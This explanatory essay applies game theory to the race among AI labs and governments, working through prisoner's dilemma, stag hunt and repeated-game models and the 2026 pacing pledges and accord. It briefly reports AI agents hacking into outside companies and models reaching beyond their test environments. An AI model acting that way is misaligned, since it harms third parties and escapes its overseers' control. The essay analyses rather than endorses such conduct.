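# Game theory as a thinking tool for AI races, commitments and cooperation

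## The games and how popular books teach them

Game theory is the study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. A description of a game lists the players (people, firms or governments), what each can do, and how much each would value every possible outcome. A few of the simplest games come up in ordinary talk about price wars and arms races, and lately in the argument over whether AI companies and governments can slow down or must race.

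Popular books have helped to spread "mental models", which are patterns of reasoning that a person can carry from one problem to another. *Super Thinking* (Weinberg and McCann, 2019) collects a great many of them for general readers. Penguin, which publishes the British edition, describes mental models as decision-making tools that shape how people see the world and act in it. Weinberg founded the internet privacy company DuckDuckGo, and McCann is a statistician who spent nearly a decade in the pharmaceutical industry.

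The book covers game theory in its seventh chapter, "Dealing with Conflict", which contains 45 of the book's 338 models by the count of Sloww, a website of book summaries. *Super Thinking Summary*, by Davies, reproduces the book's own takeaways from each chapter. Those for chapter 7 first advise looking at a conflict through game theory and asking whether it resembles a familiar case, and they name three: the prisoner's dilemma, the ultimatum game (one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything) and the war of attrition (both sides keep taking losses until one gives up). The remaining takeaways cover persuasion and framing, avoiding direct conflict, using deterrence and containment if diplomacy fails, and changing the game when it is going badly.

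Asking which game one is in is a good habit, but the answer can depend on a single number. The three games also leave out the stag hunt, which is the closest game to the prisoner's dilemma.

### One matrix, and one changed number

A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. It includes everything the player cares about, such as money, safety, reputation and even the other player's welfare. Game theory can therefore still be used when people care about each other, but the payoffs in the table have to reflect that concern.

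The payoffs here come from *The Evolution of Cooperation*, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984). Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The 5 is the temptation to exploit a cooperator, the 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, the 1 is the punishment for mutual defection, and the 0 is the sucker's payoff. The row player gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

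That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. A player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome for the players.

This game is a prisoner's dilemma because of the order of its payoffs (from highest to lowest: temptation, reward, punishment, sucker's payoff), not their size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, that order is enough for the simplest version. Axelrod adds that the reward must exceed the average of the temptation and the sucker's payoff, here 3 against 2.5, so that the players cannot escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. The two players' payoffs need not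 match or even use the same units.

In *Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Dixit and Nalebuff trace the idea to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation and its formal version to the mathematician Albert Tucker. In their business example, Coca-Cola and Pepsi each earn $10 million a month if both charge high prices and $9 million if both charge low ones. A firm that cuts its price alone earns $12 million and leaves its rival with $7 million. Cutting is the dominant strategy because it earns a firm more whatever its rival does, but when both firms cut, each earns $1 million less than if both had kept prices high. "Cooperation" in these games means cooperation between the players, and outsiders, such as customers who benefit from lower prices, may have good reason to want it to fail.

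Now change the temptation from 5 to 2 and leave everything else alone.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating now brings 3 and defecting only 2. If the other defects, defecting is still better, 1 against 0. Neither choice is dominant any more, and there are two Nash equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. It is also known as a coordination or assurance game. Mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both players, but they can get stuck at mutual defection because neither wants to be the only one cooperating.

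In the stag hunt, a player's choice depends on how much they trust the other player. Suppose they think the other will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is worth 3p on average and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above one half. With a temptation of 2.9 instead of 2, p would have to be above 91 percent. In the original prisoner's dilemma the comparison is 3p against 4p + 1, so defecting is better whatever p is. Reassuring the other player can therefore lead to cooperation in a stag hunt, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma it only shows them that they have someone to exploit.

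In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome. The standard example is two drivers speeding towards each other, where a driver who swerves loses face but both crash if neither swerves. Swapping the 1 and the 0 in the first matrix gives the payoffs. The game has two equilibria in which the players make fixed choices, and in each, one player gives way and the other does not.

### Playing again

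All of this assumes that the players meet only once. If they will meet again, defecting today can reduce a player's payoffs later. Axelrod weights later rounds by w, the value of the next round as a fraction of the present one. It is below 1 because people prefer payoffs sooner and because the next round may never come. One point in every round forever is worth 1 + w + w² + ... = 1/(1 − w), which is two points if w is 0.5 and ten if w is 0.9.

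Suppose the other player will cooperate until the first defection and then defect for ever. Steady cooperation against this permanent punishment is worth 3/(1 − w). Defecting at once brings 5 and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiply both by (1 − w), and cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, that is, when

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

With these payoffs, the threat sustains cooperation if the next round is worth at least half as much as the present one. At w = 0.9, cooperating yields 30 points and defecting yields 14. At w = 0.4, defecting does better, with about 5.7 points against 5 for cooperating.

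Milder punishments sustain cooperation only if players are more patient. Tit-for-tat cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Because it resumes cooperating as soon as the other player does, a player can defect against it on every other move and collect payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Axelrod shows that steady cooperation does at least as well as this alternation only if w, the weight players give each move relative to the one before, is at least two thirds.

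Repetition does not remove the bad outcome, though. If the other player will always defect, the best reply is to defect too, however much the future counts. Suppose each player chooses once between tit-for-tat and permanent defection, with Axelrod's figures for w = 0.9. Two tit-for-tat players get 30 each, two defectors get 10 each, and when the two types meet the defector gets 14 and the other gets 9. These payoffs form a stag hunt, so a long future adds a good equilibrium to the prisoner's dilemma but leaves the bad one in place, and the players still have to coordinate on the good one. Axelrod is fairly hopeful that they can. On the same figures, newcomers playing tit-for-tat do better than a surrounding population of defectors when as few as 5 percent of the newcomers' encounters are with each other.

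Dixit and Nalebuff illustrate the same logic with dollar amounts. A month of price-cutting gains the cheating firm $2 million, and each month of mutual price-cutting afterwards costs it $1 million, so two months of retaliation cancel the gain and any harsher punishment deters cheating. They say this works only if the players are not too impatient (their example of impatient players is governments) and can detect each other's cheating. Firms find it easier to collude on prices, which everyone can see, than on the terms of repair warranties.

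Cooperation also requires that nobody knows which round will be the last. If both players know the game will end after round ten, they both defect in that round because there are no later rounds to consider. Since nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, they both defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation never begins.

The logic is sound, but people may not follow it. Axelrod (2023), in *A Passion for Cooperation*, recalls doubting that a real opponent would reason backwards through some 200 moves, or would expect anyone else to. Dixit and Nalebuff note that people cooperate in the early rounds of fixed-length games, perhaps because they are unsure of the length or because each sees a use for the other's "irrational niceness".

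### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod proves that if the future counts for enough, no strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is best against every opponent. It is best to defect against someone who always defects, but never to defect against someone who would respond by defecting forever. Since he could not identify a best strategy from theory alone, he held a contest, an idea he took partly from computer chess tournaments.

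Axelrod invited professional game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and received fourteen. Each program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, in games of exactly 200 moves with the 5-3-1-0 payoffs. Each side would score 600 points in a game if both always cooperated and 200 if both always defected. The peace researcher Anatol Rapoport submitted the simplest program, tit-for-tat, which came first with an average of 504 points a game.

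Axelrod then published his analysis and ran a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of evolutionary biology and physics. They could no longer know which move would be last, because each move had about a third of one percent chance of ending the game. They all knew which program had won the first tournament and could design against it. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again.

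Axelrod attributes tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is "nice", meaning it is never the first to defect. In the first tournament, the top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. It also retaliates at once, which surprised Axelrod, who had expected patience to help. It forgives as soon as the other player returns to cooperation. Finally, it is clear enough for an opponent to work out how it plays. Tit-for-tat cannot outscore any opponent it faces, because a player must defect more often than its opponent to do so, and tit-for-tat never does. It won on total points by drawing more cooperation out of more opponents than any rival program did.

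The mental-models website Farnam Street describes tit-for-tat as the most effective choice for repeated games of this kind. Axelrod's findings don't support a claim that strong, because how well a strategy does depends on which other strategies it plays against. A more lenient program, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won his first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it finished twenty-fourth because other entrants had written programs that exploit leniency.

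Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects once by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating. The first then copies that defection, and they keep taking turns exploiting each other because neither has a rule for stopping. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation by chance, or it may lock both into defection at 1 point each per round.

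Something close to this happened in the first tournament. A program named JOSS played tit-for-tat, except that one time in ten it answered cooperation with defection. In its game against tit-for-tat, JOSS defected on the sixth move, and the two programs then took turns defecting. After JOSS defected again on the twenty-fifth move, both defected continuously. The game ended 241 to 236, when each could have scored 600. The same chain of retaliation starts when a player misreads the other's cooperation as defection.

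Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1 percent chance that a player would misperceive any given move. Players defected much more, but tit-for-tat still came first, mostly because less forgiving programs recovered from misunderstandings even less often. He later reported that tit-for-tat recovers better with a little generosity (letting the occasional defection pass) or contrition (accepting punishment for one's own mistaken defection without hitting back). Either would matter a great deal between rivals who can't see each other's conduct clearly.

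### Commitments and signals

In Axelrod's game, the players cannot bind themselves, and talk without action to back it is worthless. Outside the game, people sometimes can bind themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling emphasised in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that having fewer options can be an advantage. A strategic commitment is a step that removes or penalises one's own later options so that others believe a promise or threat. A used-car buyer who brings £4,000 in cash and no bank card cannot pay £4,500, and a seller who sees this may as well take the £4,000.

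It works only if the seller sees it. In the teaching text *Strategic moves and commitment*, a commitment has to be both observable and irreversible, and the standard illustration is the driver in a game of chicken who removes the steering wheel. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists cutting off one's own options alongside less drastic methods, such as changing one's own future payoffs. In the first matrix, for example, suppose both players hand a third party a deposit worth three points, which a player forfeits by defecting. Depending on the other player's move, defecting then brings 2 or −2 and cooperating brings 3 or 0, so cooperation is now dominant. This requires someone who can hold the deposits and tell who defected.

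A costly signal is an act that conveys intentions credibly because an insincere actor would find it too expensive. The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973 for the job market, where the hidden fact is ability rather than intention. Suppose employers cannot tell able applicants from others, and a degree brings an extra £20,000 in pay. If getting one costs an able student £10,000 in money and effort and a less able student £30,000, only able students will get one, and employers can treat it as evidence of ability even if it taught nothing useful. The usual contrast, also drawn in the lecture outline *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, is with "cheap talk", which is equally easy for the sincere and the insincere. A costly signal reveals what somebody is already like or wants, whereas the envelope of cash changes what the buyer can do.

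The word "commitment" has another meaning, which readers of popular books are likely to meet first. The psychologist Robert Cialdini uses it for the pull people feel to stay consistent with what they have already said or done. The Systems Thinker's *Black-Belt Mastery of Mental Models*, in its summary of Cialdini's principles, attributes this pull to self-image, saying that once people have a picture of themselves, they go to great lengths to preserve it. For example, someone who has just told a stranger with a clipboard how much they love the theatre finds it awkward to turn down the season ticket they are then offered, though they can still refuse with only some embarrassment.

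Chapter 7 of *Super Thinking* uses "commitment" in Cialdini's sense. The takeaways that Davies quotes list it as an influence model alongside Cialdini's other principles: reciprocity, liking, social proof, scarcity and authority. Chapter 3, on using time well, is closer to Schelling's sense. There Weinberg and McCann recommend commitment as a defence against present bias, the habit of overrating what is immediate, though the other party is one's future self rather than a rival.

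A reader who applies the word "commitment" from chapter 7 to promises between competitors, including AI companies, can easily confuse its two meanings. The desire to be consistent influences the person who made the promise, and it weakens when that person finds a good excuse or leaves the job. A deposit that is lost if the promise is broken still binds that person's successor.

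## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who think AI is advancing too fast also think that nobody can risk slowing down. A company that slows alone loses ground to its competitors, and a country that does so may lose much more than market share. If that makes racing a dominant strategy, the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early version of this argument in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task) would bring a decisive military advantage. He worried about safety and thought the greatest risks would come from a tight race, but he called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a delay of months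 could put them behind for good. Each would be tempted to break out of the treaty and would expect its rival to try.

By 2026, people who wanted a slowdown were describing the same problem. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories said no lab can slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this a "classic prisoner's dilemma" and adds that American labs and policymakers fear losing the lead to China. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so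 that safety work can keep up) was in everyone's interest.

Racing would look the same in a prisoner's dilemma and in a stag hunt whose players were stuck at mutual defection. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the labs to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their incentives can't be inferred from how they play. Telling the two games apart requires asking what a lab or a country would do if it were sure that the others had slowed down.

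### RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that the race may or may not be a prisoner's dilemma. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important tasks. In its model, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. One of them then develops AGI first.

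The country that comes first gets a payoff of A. The other gets B, since it can still adopt the technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which covers the harm from misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers.

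Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. Two cautious countries can each expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − c, or 7.6 − c. Its cautious rival can expect 4.4 − c. If both accelerate, neither gains an edge and each can expect 6 − c.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating alone (temptation) | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both cautious (reward) | 6 | 6 |
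| Both accelerating (punishment) | 5 | 3 |
| Cautious alone (sucker's payoff) | 3.4 | 1.4 |

With a cost of 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 3, a country whose rival is cautious would lose by accelerating, because its payoff would drop from 6 to 4.6. The game is now a coordination game, or stag hunt. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. So the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

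(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if c is larger. Here the left side is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

A big prize therefore makes the race a prisoner's dilemma only if speed has enough effect on who wins. If the cautious country's chance of winning were 0.45 instead of 0.3, accelerating would gain only 0.4, and even a cost of 1 would make this a coordination game.

As in any stag hunt, the choice then depends on trust. Suppose a country thinks its rival will be cautious with probability q. Accelerating gains the country 1.6 whatever the rival does, but it causes the loss c only if the rival is cautious, because an accelerating rival would cause that loss anyway. Caution is therefore the better choice when q × c is more than 1.6. If the loss is 3, the country must think its rival is at least 53 percent likely to be cautious. If the loss is 2, that rises to 80 percent.

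### How much danger is enough?

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Vaughn Papenhausen (2026) argues that the danger is already large enough for restraint to make sense, even by the AI companies' own estimates. Papenhausen, a philosophy lecturer, is replying partly to Aschenbrenner and partly to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its rival can strike back. Ash wrote that building AGI is the same act as firing the weapon, so a country that holds back has no answer to a rival that builds it in secret and succeeds. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

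In Papenhausen's model, each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. If both pause, each gets 0. If either side builds, the winner loses control of its AI with probability p, and both sides lose D. Otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to win.

A country that builds while its rival pauses can expect (1 − p)W − pD. That is less than the 0 it would get by pausing once p exceeds

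W/(W + D).

Ash's 50 percent threshold is correct if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Papenhausen considers nine a conservative figure, since catastrophe means that humans lose control of the future and probably go extinct. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more.

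This is a good reply to Ash's claim about 50 percent. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a country can't lose to a rival that has paused. But this reasoning assumes the country knows its rival has paused. If it instead assigns this a probability q, building still gains it (1 − p)W whatever the rival does, but adds the danger pD only if the rival has paused. Pausing is then better only when q exceeds (1 − p)W/(pD).

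The table gives the confidence a country needs in its rival before pausing pays.

| Chance of catastrophe | D = W | D = 9W | D = 99W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | pausing never pays | pausing never pays | 19% |
| 11% | pausing never pays | 90% | 8% |
| 20% | pausing never pays | 44% | 4% |
| 60% | 67% | 7% | under 1% |

Just above Papenhausen's 10 percent threshold, then, a country would need to be almost certain that its rival would cooperate. Papenhausen says only that an agreement would be stable once both sides trusted it, and calls verification and assurance the hard part. Ash's fear of losing also matters more than one would guess from the threshold. With D at 9W and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the confidence needed rises from 44 to about 62 percent if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. The game is still a stag hunt, but fewer pairs of rivals would cooperate.

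W is also debatable. One reader of the post pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks that way may rate catastrophe as far less than nine times as bad as winning is good.

### If someone will build it anyway

Several models have more pessimistic results because they start with the race already under way. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares being first to deploy AGI with being second. A catastrophe would hit both players equally, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. Players can therefore end up in what Tan calls a "suicide region", where they deploy even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had.

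Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Safe AGI is worth 10 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other player. Deploying it costs 1, and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. Leading is then worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and following is worth −20, so each player would rather lead. If each player lost 1,000 instead, both payoffs would be far worse, but leading would still be better by 7. Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose the loss is 100 again, but a developer thinks its rival's system is only 70 percent likely to be safe, compared with 80 percent for its own. It then gains 17 by deploying first, instead of 7. The extra 10 is the "saviour premium", which grows with the size of the catastrophe.

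The same cancellation occurs in the RAND model. Against a rival that is accelerating, a country gains 1.6 by accelerating too, whether the shared cost is 1 or 3. Tan's result explains why a race is so hard to leave once everyone is in it, but it doesn't show that the players would keep racing if each were confident that the other would stop. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not slow the race. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its model training after its agents hacked into outside companies in July 2026, but a temporary pause at one company is weak evidence against a prediction about the whole race.

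*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar result for firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Splitting the same total resources among more firms also raises existential risk, because each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed.

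RAND's and Papenhausen's models both assume that once one side is racing, a second racer adds no further danger, which favours racing. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change, and changing it can produce a different game. Suppose one accelerating country lowers both sides' payoffs by 1, as before, but two lower them by 3. The temptation, reward and sucker's payoff stay at 6.6, 6 and 3.4, while the payoff for mutual acceleration falls to 3. This is a game of Chicken, in which the best reply to a rival that races is to hold back. A country that slows alone is still likely to lose the race, but it does better than if it raced too. The claim that "whoever slows alone loses" justifies racing only if the second racer gains more in advantage than it adds in danger.

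### Moratoriums and sabotage

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which a state can pause and still win. In its model, a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing catastrophe, while a winner that paused has none. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, racing is the only equilibrium if the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, pausing is best whatever the rival does, and in between the states are in a stag hunt. If one state is well ahead, there can also be an equilibrium in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

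States can also attack each other's AI projects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) describes a one-shot game in which the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes to the game makes the rivalry worse. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after including risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment or proliferation.

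Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, much as a nuclear attacker can expect retaliation. In the RAND model, a believable threat would raise x, because accelerating would do less to secure first place. A RAND researcher replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't believable, because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If so, the threat doesn't reduce the temptation to race.

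### What the two camps dispute

The two camps disagree more about the probability of catastrophe and the payoffs than about game theory. In Papenhausen's own model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's view of the prize could still conclude that the game is a stag hunt if they thought catastrophe likely enough.

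They also need to agree on which risk to count. In the RAND model, c is the harm that haste adds. Someone who thinks superintelligence is very dangerous at any speed may therefore see little benefit in slowing down slightly, but a lot in a complete pause. Papenhausen's model compares building with not building at all, so the whole risk counts in favour of restraint.

The value of winning is harder to separate from the risk than in either model. Aschenbrenner treats a decisive military advantage as a reason to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the same advantage makes the race more dangerous, partly because it raises the risk of war between great powers. They call the situation a "trust dilemma", their term for a stag hunt. With x at 0.3, each extra point in the gap between winning and losing adds 0.2 to what a country gains by accelerating. If each point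 also adds more than 0.2 to the expected harm from conflict, widening the gap makes restraint more attractive.

The outcome also depends on what each side believes about the other. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. If instead one puts the harm from haste at 3 and the other puts it at 1, the less worried country will accelerate whatever its rival does, and the more worried one will do better by accelerating too. A mistaken belief can have the same effect. Suppose both countries put the harm at 3, but each thinks there is an even chance that the other puts it at 1. Neither can then be more than 50 percent confident that its rival will hold back, which is below the 53 percent it needs to hold back itself, so both race.

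Some evidence suggests that governments have become more worried. Roussel and colleagues point to expert warnings, opinion polls, new AI safety institutes and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. However, most of their examples come from the United States, Britain and their allies, and President Trump revoked one of them, the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. What China's leaders think matters more to an American government deciding whether to slow down. Papenhausen notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned "loss of control" risks in a speech, but admits that it is hard for an outsider to interpret this.

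## Can rival labs and governments hold each other to restraint?

The threat of retaliation deters defection only if there is a later round in which to retaliate. An AI race may not have one, because the country that reaches AGI first may never again have to face its rival on equal terms.

### When one round can end the game

Abraham and colleagues add this problem to a repeated version of their model. The countries choose their pace again in every round, and each round has some chance, h, that one of them develops AGI and the game ends. The countries rely on the permanent punishment from the first section, in which both accelerate from then on if either does.

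Take the figures that made the one-shot race a prisoner's dilemma, with a shared cost of 1, and ignore for the moment what the countries earn from AI before AGI arrives. A country that breaks the agreement gains 1.6 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI doesn't arrive, it gains nothing, because its rival then accelerates too. Either way it bears the cost of 1, since at least one country will be accelerating when AGI comes. Breaking the agreement therefore pays only if

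1.6h > 1,

which means that AGI must be more than 62.5 percent likely to arrive in that round. The one-shot game is the case where h is 1.

A round lasts as long as a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each month. If the response takes six months, AGI has a 47 percent chance of arriving before it, and restraint holds. The chance rises to 72 percent if the response takes a year, and restraint fails. At 30 percent a month, restraint fails even if the response takes only three months.

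The model keeps h fixed, but h would probably rise as the technology improved. If both countries know the date when h will permanently exceed 62.5 percent, the agreement unravels from that date back to the present, much as cooperation does in a game with a known last round. Uncertainty about the date could help preserve the agreement.

When AGI is a long way off, what countries earn before it arrives outweighs the other payoffs. Restraint then holds only if two cautious countries earn more in the meantime than two accelerating ones. They may not, since faster development also brings better products to sell.

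### Pacing under a shared risk

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when firms would slow down without government intervention. In its model, two firms earn profits continuously in a race with no finish line, and each can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady speed, which is slower than a racing firm's. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Otherwise there is no danger. Pacing means that both firms advance exactly as fast as safety research.

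Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 20 percent a year (α), a rival's full-speed development lowers them by 15 percent (β), and safety research moves at half of full speed (g). If both firms race instead of pacing, the profits of each grow faster by

(1 − g)(α − β) = 2.5 percentage points a year.

A firm that slows to the pace of safety research while its rival races on gives up more:

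(1 − g)α = 10 percentage points a year.

In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm passes the safety line. If that risk is below 2.5 percent a year, the firms race. Threatening a permanent race cannot stop them, because they prefer that race to pacing. If the risk is above 10 percent, endless racing is not an equilibrium, since a leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between 2.5 and 10 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria and both firms prefer pacing, as in a stag hunt.

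In that middle range, even a small loss from slowing down can keep the race going. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival never slows down would end up only about 1.5 percent worse off by slowing down than by racing, but it still prefers to race. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. If safety research moved at three quarters of full speed, they would fall to 1.25 and 5 percent. Pacing is harder when it starts late. When capabilities are already far ahead of safety, even evenly matched firms may keep racing, because they would lose growth during a pause and existing models would stay dangerous while safety research caught up.

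All of this assumes each firm can see how capable the other's models are. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep each new model internal for a fixed time, so rivals learn of it only on release. A firm can then build a lead before its rivals respond. The table applies their formulas to the figures above, with profits discounted at 10 percent a year.

| Risk of disaster per year | Equilibria if capabilities are public | Longest delay that pacing survives |
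|---|---|---|
| 2% | racing | none |
| 2.6% | racing or pacing | 2 months |
| 3% | racing or pacing | 11 months |
| 5% | racing or pacing | nearly 5 years |
| above 10% | pacing | any delay |

Secrecy does the most damage when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. The model may be too pessimistic because its firms care about their own lost profits but not about anyone else's losses. It may also be too optimistic because, in the version with hidden models, only released models are dangerous. But Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

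### What the labs promised in 2026

A promise of restraint is more believable if whoever makes it would lose something by breaking it and others could see the breach. The July staff statement contains no promise of restraint, because its signatories only asked the government for help. But each lab learned from it that many of its competitors' employees wanted a way to slow down.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

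1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first. This is a promise to let evaluators watch the company, and Anthropic could keep it without slowing down. But if Anthropic broke a later promise, evaluators could help reveal the breach sooner, and they would certainly notice if Anthropic shut them out. They had started work by the end of November.

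Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the proposal within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. They gave up nothing by supporting it, and we could infer little from their support even if the race were a stag hunt. In the first section's version of that game, even a player who intends to defect does better if the other cooperates. A lab that planned to keep racing would likewise want its rivals to slow down, so it too would have reason to back the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is wary of Amodei's own motives, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

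The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with executives from five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia, as Mascellino reports. Under its four undertakings, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves.

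Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the Accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. The companies also don't have to publish their audit results, so a rival might never hear of a breach. Gan models three labs that divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research. Racing labs put half of it into capability research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

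If one lab cut its capability research almost to nothing, the other two would only reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk would fall to 57 percent. A rule that held all three labs to the same slow pace would reduce the risk to 6 percent and lengthen the most dangerous stage of development from 18 months to 69. If the Accord's audits instead led every lab to spend five times as much on safety, the risk would still be about 54 percent, partly because the labs would respond by racing harder.

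Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. This follows largely from the assumption that each lab picks one pace for the whole race, so none can retaliate when another speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can retaliate, and they can keep to a safe pace without outside enforcement if the risk is high enough and they see each other's progress soon enough.

### Delays and exceptions

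Anthropic took several steps alongside Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), it has delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't good enough by then. It will also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that more than 100 technical employees are moving from capability teams to projects such as alignment.

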